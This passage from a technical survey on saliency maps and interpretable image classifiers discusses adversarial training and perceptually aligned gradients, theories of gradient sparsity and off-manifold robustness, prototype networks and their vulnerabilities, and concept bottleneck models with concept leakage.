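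These scores come from grids of photographs of different classes. Each score is the share of a map's positive values that falls on the photograph of the class the map explains, so a map spread evenly over a two-by-two grid would score 25%. The table shows some results for frozen networks. CLIP learned from captioned pictures, "supervised" networks learned from labelled ones, and the others learned without labels.

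| Frozen network | Attribution method | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CLIP | Relevance propagation | 19% | 51% |
| ResNet-50, MoCov2 | Relevance propagation | 50% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, BYOL | Relevance propagation | 48% | 66% |
| ResNet-50, DINO | Relevance propagation | 52% | 92% |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | Chefer and colleagues | 34% | 50% |
| ViT-B/16, DINO | Chefer and colleagues | 31% | 43% |
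| ViT-B/16, MoCov3 | Chefer and colleagues | 48% | 52% |

The transformers' accuracy changed by −1.2 to +0.4 points. Neither loss rewards a map for its location or sparsity, so this comparison avoids the circularity of the masking tests. The grid also gives a reasonable idea of where the evidence should be, although it is unlike the photographs the networks were trained on.

On conventional networks, Grad-CAM and gradient × input did not improve consistently. On single photographs with bounding boxes, transformer maps made with Chefer and colleagues' method improved by only 0.2 to 2.3 points. A map that doesn't depend on the class can still score well on a photograph of one object, which leaves less room for improvement.

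Attention rollout gained up to 4.8 points on the grid test, which is puzzling because standard rollout uses only attention weights, and those were frozen. The gain may come from a modified version of rollout or a different selection of test pictures, so it shouldn't count as evidence that the new loss improved the explanation.

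## Adversarial training and the gradients it produces, from 2018

Adversarial training is meant to make a classifier harder to fool with small changes to an image. Although it doesn't optimize for explanations, the gradient maps of the resulting networks often trace the edges of objects instead of looking like random noise. Researchers call these perceptually aligned gradients and still disagree about what causes them.

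### Training on the worst nearby picture

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each picture within a set $\Delta$ of permitted alterations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(x+\delta, y; \theta)\Bigr]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $L$ is the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training pictures $x$ with labels $y$. The set $\Delta$ usually takes one of two forms. A per-pixel budget lets the attack change every pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. A Euclidean budget limits the length of the whole alteration, $\sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + \dots}$, so the attack can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

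No program can try every alteration, so it searches for a bad one:

1. Add a small random alteration to the picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move the pixels a little in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the alteration now exceeds the budget, cut it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture.

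This is slow. With 40 repetitions, each adjustment of the weights needs 40 extra forward and backward passes.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, plotted the gradient of the loss for networks trained on digits, CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet, a standard large collection of photographs. The gradients of ordinary networks looked noisy, while those of adversarially trained ("robust") networks followed edges and other features that people would notice. The researchers processed the gradients only by rescaling the values and clipping the extremes. Because they used the loss, adding the same function to every logit would not have changed the maps.

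They called these experiments "only exploratory". Two years later, the survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) still cautioned that claims about robust networks matching human vision rested mostly on visualisations.

Tsipras and colleagues attribute the effect to the choice of $\Delta$. People ignore tiny changes to pixels, so a network that has learned to ignore them too should be closer to human vision. This explains what a robust network ignores, but not what it uses instead. Their mathematical example is more informative. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals $y$ 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, say 900, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $0.1y$ and standard deviation 1. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting $y$, but the average of all 900 has the right sign about 99.9% of the time.

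An attack that can change each feature by up to 0.2 can shift the mean of every weak feature from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$, and a classifier that uses their average is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature only moves from 1 to 0.8, so a classifier that uses it alone is still right 95% of the time. Adversarial training therefore leads the classifier to rely on the strong feature, which lowers its ordinary accuracy by almost five points. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack is unavoidable in this setting, since any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 99% is right at most 19% of the time under attack.

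The first classifier's gradient map is spread over 900 features, and the second classifier's map marks just one. Both maps are exact because both classifiers are linear. The second map is easier to read because its classifier uses less of the available evidence.

### Generating pictures with a robust classifier

Tsipras and colleagues also attacked trained networks, allowing far larger changes to the pictures than they had in training. On CIFAR-10, the Euclidean limit on these changes was 4.7 instead of 0.314. Pictures altered to fool an ordinary network looked like noisy versions of the originals, but people could often take those altered to fool a robust network for pictures of another class.

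In 2019, Santurkar and colleagues used this to generate images, as Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) describe in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* Like feature visualisation, the method repeatedly changes the image along the input gradient to raise the classifier's output for a chosen class.

A recent test suggests that the results depend heavily on the class. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) repeatedly started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network gave a chosen class a probability above 0.9. They then estimated in how many independent directions the resulting images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 to 20 for real photographs of a class. Nearly any kind of noise could therefore become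 a "cat" after a small change.

Across 18 networks, the more robust ones accepted a narrower range of images. But even in the most robust, that range was still far from the range of real photographs, and only the few classes that came close showed signs of agreement with human perception. This test is stricter than showing selected examples, and its results weaken the idea that robust networks have learned what objects look like in general.

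### Why a per-pixel budget favours few pixels

A linear classifier shows how the shape of the budget can affect the map. Its score is $w \cdot x + b$, its label is the sign of the score, and its margin is $y(w \cdot x + b)$, which is positive when the label is right. The worst alteration moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction hurts, $\delta_i = -y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, and lowers the margin by

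$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

The we weights $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ both have a length of 1, but the absolute values add up to 1 in the first set and 2 in the second. With no bias, both sets give a margin of 1 on a picture with pixel values 1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. An attack with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ reduces the first margin to 0.9 and the second to 0.8, so adversarial training favours the single large weight.

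With a Euclidean budget of 0.1, each margin shrinks by 0.1 times the length of that classifier's weight vector, so both fall to 0.9 and neither classifier has an advantage.

Whether a per-pixel budget favours few weights also depends on the picture. If all four pixels are 1, the spread-out weights start with a margin of 2 and keep 1.8, while the single weight keeps 0.9. The budget favours sparse weights when the evidence in many pixels is weak, because those pixels then lose more margin than they add, as in the example with 900 weak features.

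A deep network is roughly linear near any one image, so for a small budget $\varepsilon$, the attack raises the loss by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute input gradients. Adversarial training therefore acts much like a gradient penalty that uses absolute values instead of squares.

### A theorem for two-layer networks

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, published a more general result in October 2026. Earlier theoretical arguments by Etmann and colleagues (2019) and Chalasani and colleagues (2020) had covered linear classifiers. The new theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and two classes:

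$$f(x) = b_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

The training objective combines the ordinary loss, the average amount by which an attack within the budget can push the output towards the wrong label, and weight decay, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights.

The theorem describes what happens as the number of training pictures $n$ and the number of neurons $m$ grow while $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ shrink at matching rates. For example, $m$ may equal $n$, with $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ both equal to $n^{-1/3}$, which is 0.1 for 1,000 pictures and 0.01 for a million. The trained networks, or at least a subsequence of them, then converge to a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, it is one that minimises

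$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_* \, p(x)\,dx + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the density of the data, $\alpha$ is the limit of $\lambda/\varepsilon$, and $[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$ is the Barron semi-norm, which measures the smallest weight-decay penalty among networks that compute $f$. The shape of the budget determines how the first term measures the gradient. A per-pixel budget gives the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which tends to produce gradients with few large entries, while a Euclidean budget gives the gradient's length, which does not have this tendency.

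Lunk and colleagues acknowledge that the objective coincides with standard adversarial training only for certain losses and that the proof doesn't cover deeper networks. The proof also requires that weight decay and the budget shrink at the same rate, that the data have a positive density throughout the region, and that some function with a finite Barron semi-norm achieve the lowest expected loss.

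The theorem is also less relevant to ordinary classifiers because the extra term affects the result only where several classifiers tie for the lowest expected loss. With the loss $|f(x) - y|$ and labels of 0 and 1, ties occur wherever both labels are equally likely, because every output between 0 and 1 has the same expected loss. Cross-entropy has a single best score at each input where both labels occur, so there is no tie to break. The extra term still influences training while the budget is positive, but the theorem describes the limit as the budget goes to zero.

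In one experiment, the inputs were points in a square, and those in the middle had random labels. The boundary between the classes in this middle region ran parallel to the axes with a per-pixel budget, so the gradient there had one large entry and one near zero. The boundary was roughly diagonal with a Euclidean budget.

For larger networks, Lunk and colleagues used Hoyer sparsity. For a map $g$ with $d$ values, it is

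$$\frac{\sqrt{d} - \dfrac{\sum_i |g_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}}}{\sqrt{d} - 1}$$

This is 1 for the weights $(1,0,0,0)$ and 0 for $(0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5)$. Multiplying a map by a constant doesn't change this value, which is useful because robust networks have smaller gradients overall.

A two-layer network trained to distinguish frogs from ships had a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay. Standard adversarial training raised it to 0.20, and training with the theorem's objective raised it to 0.22. On a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 for ImageNet, sparsity rose with the per-pixel budget. Even small budgets made the CIFAR-10 maps sparser with little loss of accuracy. Training the ResNet18 with a Euclidean budget instead changed the summed gradients but did not increase Hoyer sparsity, which fell as the budget grew.

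This contrast is good evidence that the per-pixel budget causes the sparsity. Most values in the maps are extremely small, but very few are exactly zero, so the maps aren't strictly sparse. In the experiments, sparsity also increased with larger budgets, whereas the theorem concerns budgets that shrink to zero, so the linear example may explain the results more directly.

### Gradients that stay close to the data

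Sparsity can't be the whole explanation for recognisable gradients, because adversarial training with Euclidean budgets produces them too. Srinivas and colleagues propose off-manifold robustness instead. They assume that photographs occupy only a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. Some small changes to a photograph produce another plausible photograph, but most lead off the surface to something no camera would record. A network is off-manifold robust if changes that lead off the surface affect its output much less than changes that stay on it.

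They prove that, for very small changes, this is the same as having a gradient that points along the surface. If $\nabla^{\text{on}} f$ is the part of the gradient that does so, the relevant measure is

$$\frac{\|\nabla f - \nabla^{\text{on}} f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

The earlier example of two neighbouring pixels that always have the same value fits this account, with the line $x_1 = x_2$ as the surface. The three scores below are equal everywhere on that line, so they cannot be distinguished using training pictures.

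| Score | Share of the squared gradient off the surface | Drop under a per-pixel attack of 0.1 | Drop under a Euclidean attack of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5x_1 - 3x_2$ | 94% | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| $2x_1$ | 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 0% | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Both attacks penalise the first score, whose map is noisy. Removing the part of its gradient that lies off the surface doesn't reduce accuracy, which Srinivas and colleagues give as one reason why robust training should remove it. A Euclidean budget then favours $x_1 + x_2$, whose map is even. A per-pixel budget favours neither that score nor $2x_1$, which has a sparser map, half of which points off the surface. The two theories therefore explain different properties, and a very sparse gradient need not lie along the data surface.

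They also start from opposite assumptions. Lunk and colleagues require positive density at every point in the region, so there is no thin surface for a point to leave.

Srinivas and colleagues divide each picture into signal, which carries information about the label, and distractor, which doesn't. They prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier lie entirely on the signal, and suggest that people find a trained network's gradients recognisable when they also lie entirely on the signal. If a classifier distinguishes cats from dogs and the backgrounds are unrelated to the label, the animal is the signal. In the horse pictures from the photo agency, however, the watermark predicts the label and so counts as signal, which means that a gradient could lie entirely on the signal and still highlight the watermark.

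To test the theory, they trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different kinds and strengths of robust training, ten times each. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and rebuilds them, and measured how much the outputs changed along it and away from it. To measure how recognisable a gradient was, they compared it with a gradient from a diffusion model, which generates pictures, using a standard measure of visual similarity. The results fell into three ranges:

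- With little robust training, the networks were accurate but reacted more to changes off the surface than along it, and their gradients looked noisy.
- With a moderate amount, the reaction to changes off the surface fell, accuracy held up, and the gradients were most similar to those of the diffusion model.
- With too much, the networks also stopped reacting to changes along the surface. Accuracy fell steeply and the gradients became less similar again.

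The decline in the third range is evidence against the idea that more robustness always gives better maps. But nobody asked people to judge the gradients. A diffusion model's gradient is also an odd standard for a theory about the signal alone, because the model has to generate the background as well as the object. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is only a proxy, and that they have not rigorously proved that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness.

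### Feature leakage

A gradient map can also highlight places where evidence appears in other pictures but not in the one being explained, which is called feature leakage. Suppose each picture has a digit in either its top or bottom half, chosen at random, and nothing useful in the other half. A linear classifier has to apply similar weights to both halves because the digit could be in either. Its gradient is the same for every picture, so the map for a picture with the digit at the top also shows a digit at the bottom.

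The map correctly shows that a digit at the bottom would have changed the score, but it is misleading as an explanation of why the classifier chose this label. The same thing may have happened in Birchfield's experiment, where gradient maps often peaked on a corner that had no marker.

A non-linear network can avoid leakage by responding to the bottom half of an image only when it contains a clear digit. Adversarial training encourages this, because an attack could otherwise draw a faint digit in the empty half. In 2021, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli tested whether gradients mark the useful parts of an image. According to Srinivas and colleagues, the gradients of robust models in that test highlighted the regions that distinguish the classes rather than distractors.

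In a related test, Srinivas and colleagues added a letter "A" to pictures of digits as a distractor, then compared the effects of noise on the digit and on the letter. An ordinary ResNet18 was less sensitive to noise on the letter, and the difference was much larger for a robust one. An advantage of this experiment is that it measures the network's behaviour directly, without relying on a map. But the "A" carried no information about the label, so the experiment tests only whether robust networks ignore useless features, not shortcuts.

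### Other ways to shape the gradient

Gong and colleagues proposed a variant in 2024 that replaces the fixed budget with a penalty on the alteration, chosen to give the gradient certain properties. The principle is easiest to see with one pixel. If the gradient is $g$ and the attack pays $\delta^2/2c$ for changing the pixel by $\delta$, its net gain is

$$g\delta - \frac{\delta^2}{2c}$$

The best choice is $\delta = cg$, for a gain of $cg^2/2$. Training against this attack therefore penalises the squared gradient, to a first approximation. A different penalty on $\delta$ produces a different penalty on the gradient, so a developer can choose the penalty on $\delta$ to suit the kind of map they want. SCAAT (saliency constrained adaptive adversarial training), a 2023 method, uses the saliency map itself to guide the attack.

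A 1-Lipschitz network limits the gradient by design. For any two pictures,

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \|x - x'\|_2$$

so the gradient is never longer than 1. One can build such a network from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. If its margin is 0.5, no alteration shorter than 0.5 can change the label, a guarantee that adversarial training does not provide.

Fel considers these networks a second way, besides training on human maps, to bring classifiers closer to human reasoning, and his analysis links their robustness to explanations that match such reasoning. Lunk and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper by Serrurier and colleagues, which offers theoretical and experimental evidence that 1-Lipschitz networks trained with a loss based on optimal transport produce clearer gradient maps. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one collection of points onto another as efficiently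 as possible.

A limit on the Lipschitz constant can't by itself explain clear gradient maps. The function $0.01\sin(100x)$ is 1-Lipschitz, yet its slope can go from 1 to −1 when $x$ changes by about 0.03. The limit also applies only to the gradient's Euclidean norm, so it allows $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5)$ equally. If the maps are steadier or sparser than the limit requires, the loss or the network's architecture must contribute.

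Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reversed the usual procedure by training classifiers directly to have perceptually aligned gradients. They found that this made the classifiers significantly more robust, and that better alignment brought more robustness. This result makes it less likely that the gradients' appearance is just a side effect of the attacks used in training.

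### The price in accuracy and stability

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, published in March 2026, measured the drawbacks of adversarial training that limits how much each pixel can change. It used Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The table gives results for input gradients. The Gini index measures sparsity, from 0 for an even map to nearly 1 when a single pixel has all the attribution. A higher ROAD score means that removing the top-ranked pixels harms the classifier's predictions more.

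| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gini index | Output instability | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial with smoothing | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
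| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial with smoothing | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette, ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette, adversarial with smoothing | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

On CIFAR-10, the maps became much sparser, but the error rate on unperturbed images roughly doubled, from 9.1% to 19.5%. Training allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1, over six times the limit Tsipras and colleagues used on this dataset, so a smaller limit might reduce accuracy less. On ImageNette, the limit was only 1/255, but accuracy still fell by more than 25 percentage points, and the maps hardly became sparser.

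The column for output instability shows relative output stability, or ROS, for which lower values are better. With $\phi$ for the map and $z$ for the logits,

$$\mathrm{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x) - \phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\bigl(\|z(x) - z(x')\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\bigr)}$$

where $x'$ ranges over nearby pictures with the same predicted label, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. A high value means that the map changes a lot while the logits barely change. Adversarial training made this worse on all three datasets, and the researchers describe the result as a trade-off between sparsity and stability.

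Part of the trade-off may come from the formula for ROS, which divides the map's relative change by the change in the logits. Adversarial training is supposed to keep the logits steady, which makes the denominator smaller. If the map's relative change falls from 2 to 1 while the change in the logits falls from 0.8 to 0.3, ROS rises from 2.5 to 3.3, even though the map has become steadier. Sparse maps also have many values close to zero, and a pixel that goes from 0.001 to 0.003 counts as a change of 200%. When the researchers instead added noise to pictures and compared the maps with SSIM, the robust networks' maps were more stable than the ordinary networks'.

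Their remedy is to smooth the feature maps inside the network. A block after the first group of layers takes the feature maps $A$, blurs each channel with a small Gaussian filter $G_\sigma$, mixes the channels with learned weights and adds the result to the original:

$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times 1}\bigl(G_\sigma(A)\bigr)$$

The idea comes from a calculation for a single-layer model $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, where $H$ is a smooth function. The gradient can change between two pictures by at most

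$$\sup|H''| \; \|w\|^2 \; \|x - x'\|$$

so a function that bends less gives steadier maps. The researchers expect smoother feature maps to reduce the bending in a deep network as well, but the calculation doesn't prove it.

Smoothing lowered ROS clearly on Fashion-MNIST, from 13.12 to 11.77, but only from 2.55 to 2.54 on CIFAR-10. For gradient maps, smoothing never brought ROS back to its level under ordinary training. Other filters gave mixed results. A median filter reduced ROS on Fashion-MNIST to 10.01 for gradients, but raised it from 9.19 to 11.94 for integrated gradients. Smoothing improved stability under noise, most clearly on ImageNette, where it also lowered accuracy by another four points.

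The 65 graduate students noticed the difference. These are their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral:

| Statement | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map gives enough information to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| The map leads me to trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

When they saw all three maps side by side, 58% of the students found the smoothed version easiest to understand, 27% chose the adversarial one and 15% the ordinary one. Some described the adversarial maps as "sharper but incomplete". The improvement over ordinary training is large, but the best ratings are only slightly above neutral.

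It is also a little worrying that the students gave the robust classifiers' decisions higher trust ratings, even though those classifiers make about twice as many mistakes. The study did not test whether the maps helped anyone predict a classifier's output or find a fault in it.

### Sparse maps and faithful maps

The ROAD scores don't rise and fall with sparsity. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training raised sparsity, measured by the Gini index, from 0.54 to 0.74, but the ROAD score fell from 0.22 to 0.21. On ImageNette, smoothing raised the ROAD score from 0.13 to 0.19 with almost no change in sparsity. Adversarial training improved both measures on only one of the three datasets, CIFAR-10.

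Even that improvement is hard to interpret, because each score comes from a different network, and a network that relies on fewer pixels can score better for that reason alone, as with the masking methods. Smoothing inside the network may also have improved the ImageNette score by making the maps blurrier, since Song and colleagues found that blurring a finished map usually improves its ROAD score.

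A map can also become sparse by leaving out evidence that the network uses. Lunk and colleagues expect their penalty to make the gradient zero for many pictures and sparse only for those near the boundary between classes. A picture far from the boundary would then have a blank map, even though its label still depends on what it shows. Similarly, the gradient map of the watermark classifier with a flat response misses the watermark. A small attack on the watermark doesn't affect the classifier's score, so adversarial training doesn't penalize this response.

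Like a plain gradient penalty, adversarial training could even strengthen a shortcut. An attack limited to 0.1 per pixel can erase a faint patch of fur, but only a tenth of a watermark that changes the pixels by 1. Tsipras and colleagues would call the watermark the robust feature here. A network trained on such pictures might ignore the fur and depend more on the watermark. If the network's response weren't flat, its map would be sparser, easier to recognise and quite possibly more faithful, but the network would be worse at recognising horses.

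## Architectures trained to carry their own explanation, from 2019

Explaining a prediction from a network trained with region guidance, a gradient penalty or adversarial training still requires an attribution method, and the resulting map may not reflect how the model made the prediction. Since 2019, several groups have instead built networks that compute their predictions through steps a person can inspect. A prototype network compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. A concept bottleneck predicts named attributes, such as wing colour, and computes the label from those alone. For any one photograph, the layers of a B-cos network multiply out to a single set of weights on the pixels.

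### Scoring a photograph by its resemblance to training patches

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, a conference paper of 2019, introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet. It begins with the layers of an ordinary convolutional network. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, these produce a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each with a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. A prototype is a list of the same length, and every class has ten of them. The network compares prototype $p$ with cell $z$ by computing

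$$s = \log\frac{\|z-p\|^2 + 1}{\|z-p\|^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.7, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6, and an exact match gives 9.2. The highest of the 49 similarities becomes the prototype's score, and the last layer adds up the scores with weights to get each logit.

In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.499 against a head prototype of that species, and the wing scored 4.392 against a wing prototype. The viewer sees each matching patch beside the training patch it resembles, with the points it contributed. Unlike a post-hoc map, this panel shows quantities that the network used to compute the label.

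Training has three stages, which the developer can repeat:

1. Train the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. The last layer stays fixed, with a weight of 1 from each prototype to its own class and −0.5 to every other class.
2. Replace each prototype with the nearest cell from any training photograph of its class. This is the projection step.
3. Freeze everything except the last layer and adjust its weights. A penalty pushes the weights between prototypes and other classes towards zero, so that the network relies less on arguments such as "it is this species because it doesn't look like that one".

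The loss in the first stage adds two terms to the cross-entropy, each with its own strength. With $P_y$ for the prototypes of the correct class, they are averages over the training photographs of

$$\min_{p \in P_y}\,\min_{z}\,\|z-p\|^2 \quad\text{and}\quad -\min_{p \notin P_y}\,\min_{z}\,\|z-p\|^2$$

Training pulls at least one cell of each photograph towards a prototype of the right class and pushes all its cells away from the prototypes of other classes. This doesn't require anyone to label parts such as heads or wings.

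Before projection, a prototype is only a list of numbers, and drawing it would require something like feature visualisation. After projection, it equals the activations at one place in a real photograph, so the viewer can look at that photograph instead. Projection could change the predictions, but Chen and colleagues prove that it won't if the prototypes move only slightly and the top two logits are far enough apart. With ten prototypes per class, the proof requires a gap of almost 14. The woodpecker's head and wing together scored 10.9, so the guarantee probably covers only very confident predictions.

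To draw a prototype, the program enlarges the prototype's similarity map to the size of the training photograph, then crops the photograph to the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values. As with class activation maps, pixels outside the rectangle also affect the cell, so a prototype that looks like a head may partly reflect the background around it.

Still, this design could reveal some shortcuts that a saliency map would miss. If a network had learned to recognise horses by a watermark, one of its ten "horse" prototypes might well be a patch of the watermark, and a person could find it by looking through the prototypes, without needing a watermarked test photograph.

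### Patches that match for reasons nobody can see

According to *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of such models, researchers call ProtoPNet inherently interpretable because its last layer is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two reasons follow from the design. The third is an assumption about what the convolutional layers have learned, and *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that it can fail.

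They argue that the panels make sense only if patches that are similar by the network's measure also look similar to people, and vice versa. To test the first direction, they altered photographs of birds by at most 8/255 per pixel, a change people can't see. The attack lowered a prototype's similarity to the place where the network had found it and raised its similarity to somewhere else. In one case, a prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's stomach better than it had matched the head. The predicted label stayed correct in these examples, so a viewer could not have detected the attack from the prediction.

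Hoffmann and colleagues then attacked 200 correctly classified photographs, trying the five best-matching prototypes for each. The attack moved at least one of the five in 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 as the base network, and in 93.0% with a ResNet-34. These rates are a little higher than they would be for a single prototype, because the attack had five attempts per photograph. Adversarial training cut them to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% with the ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with the ResNet-34. An attacker can also rearrange saliency maps without changing the label.

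In their second experiment, which needed no attacker, they chose half of the 200 bird species at random and saved the training photographs of those species with heavy JPEG compression, which leaves faint blocky marks. This could happen by accident if the pictures came from two sources. They then tested the networks on photographs with the same pattern of compression and on the originals.

| Base network | Same compression as in training | Original photographs | Original photographs, after training with random compression |
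|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 76.3% |

The networks had learned to use the compression marks. Yet the panels for compressed photographs looked sensible, with heads matched to heads. When the researchers showed a network the uncompressed version of the same photograph, the similarity scores fell sharply and different prototypes scored highest. Compressing random training pictures from all species mostly solved the problem, but a developer would have to suspect compression before trying this.

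A panel shows two patches and a number but, like a saliency map, doesn't show whether the network responded to the shape of the beak, its colour or the grain of the image file. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that such flaws are easy to spot in pictures of birds but harder in medical scans. The HIVE study, which included prototype networks, found that even with everyday pictures, people tended to believe explanations of wrong predictions as well as correct ones.

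### Naming the evidence before choosing the label

Unlike a prototype panel, a concept bottleneck names the concepts it uses. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network with two parts. The first, $g$, turns an image $x$ into a short list of concept values, and the second, $f$, turns that list into the prediction $f(g(x))$. A developer can convert an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match its concept.

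This requires concept labels for the training images. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays in which radiologists had graded ten features, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, along with the severity of arthritis on a four-level scale. They also used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labeled with 112 yes-or-no attributes. The bird labels contained many errors, so for each attribute the researchers gave every photograph of a species that species' most common label. For example, if most photographs of a crow species were labeled as showing black wings, the rest were given that label too.

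There are three ways to train the two parts:

- Independent training fits $g$ to the concept labels and, separately, fits $f$ to the true concept values.
- Sequential training fits $g$ first, then fits $f$ to the values that $g$ predicts.
- Joint training fits both at once, by minimising the sum below.

$$L_Y\bigl(f(g(x)), y\bigr) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\bigl(g_j(x), c_j\bigr)$$

Here $L_Y$ is the loss on the label $y$, $L_{C_j}$ is the loss on concept $c_j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter.

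Because $f$ receives only the concepts, a person can correct one of them and see how that affects the label. Suppose the score for "goldfinch" is 3 times "black wings" plus 4 times "yellow belly". The network predicts 0.9 for "black wings" and 0.2 for "yellow belly", so the score is 3.5. A birdwatcher sees that the belly is yellow and changes 0.2 to 1, which raises the score to 6.7. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections and report that accuracy rose well above that of a standard network. A network that predicts concepts only as a side task can't be corrected this way, because changing its concept values doesn't affect the label.

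The correction changes only a number inside the model. Correcting the "swelling" value can improve the prediction even if swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it. Likewise, the statement "without the narrowed joint, the model would not have predicted severe arthritis" is a claim only about the model.

How much a correction helps depends on how well the concepts cover the task. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) gave the second part of an independently trained knee model the radiologists' values for all ten features. The typical error in severity was 0.16 of a grade, compared with 0.44 when the model had to predict the features itself. But radiologists use these same features to grade arthritis, so a doctor who supplies all ten has already done most of the grading. Correcting one or two would be more practical, but *Adaptive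 Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that there was still no principled way to do this.

### Leakage through the concepts

A concept unit usually outputs a number on a continuous scale, and that number can contain information beyond the concept the unit is named for, which researchers call leakage. Suppose goldfinches and yellow warblers both have yellow bellies. A network could output 0.8 for every goldfinch and 0.95 for every warbler. Both values count as "yes", so the network's concept accuracy is perfect, but $f$ can use the difference to tell the species apart. If someone changes either value to 1, that information is lost and the prediction may get worse.

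Margeloiu and colleagues looked for leakage by training knee models with a single concept each. They compared each one with a model given only the radiologists' true grade for that concept. If the model that has to predict the concept does better than the one given the true grade, the extra information must have come through the concept unit. The table shows the typical error in the severity grade (root mean square error).

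| Model | One concept, range over the ten | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, one concept worked nearly as well as ten. The single unit had evidently become a measure of severity, regardless of which concept it was named after. Margeloiu and colleagues consider the sequential models about equal to the true values, but the models did slightly better for nine of the ten concepts. Perhaps a predicted value such as 1.6 contains information that a radiologist's whole-number grade leaves out. If so, a little information can leak even when the label plays no part in training the concepts.

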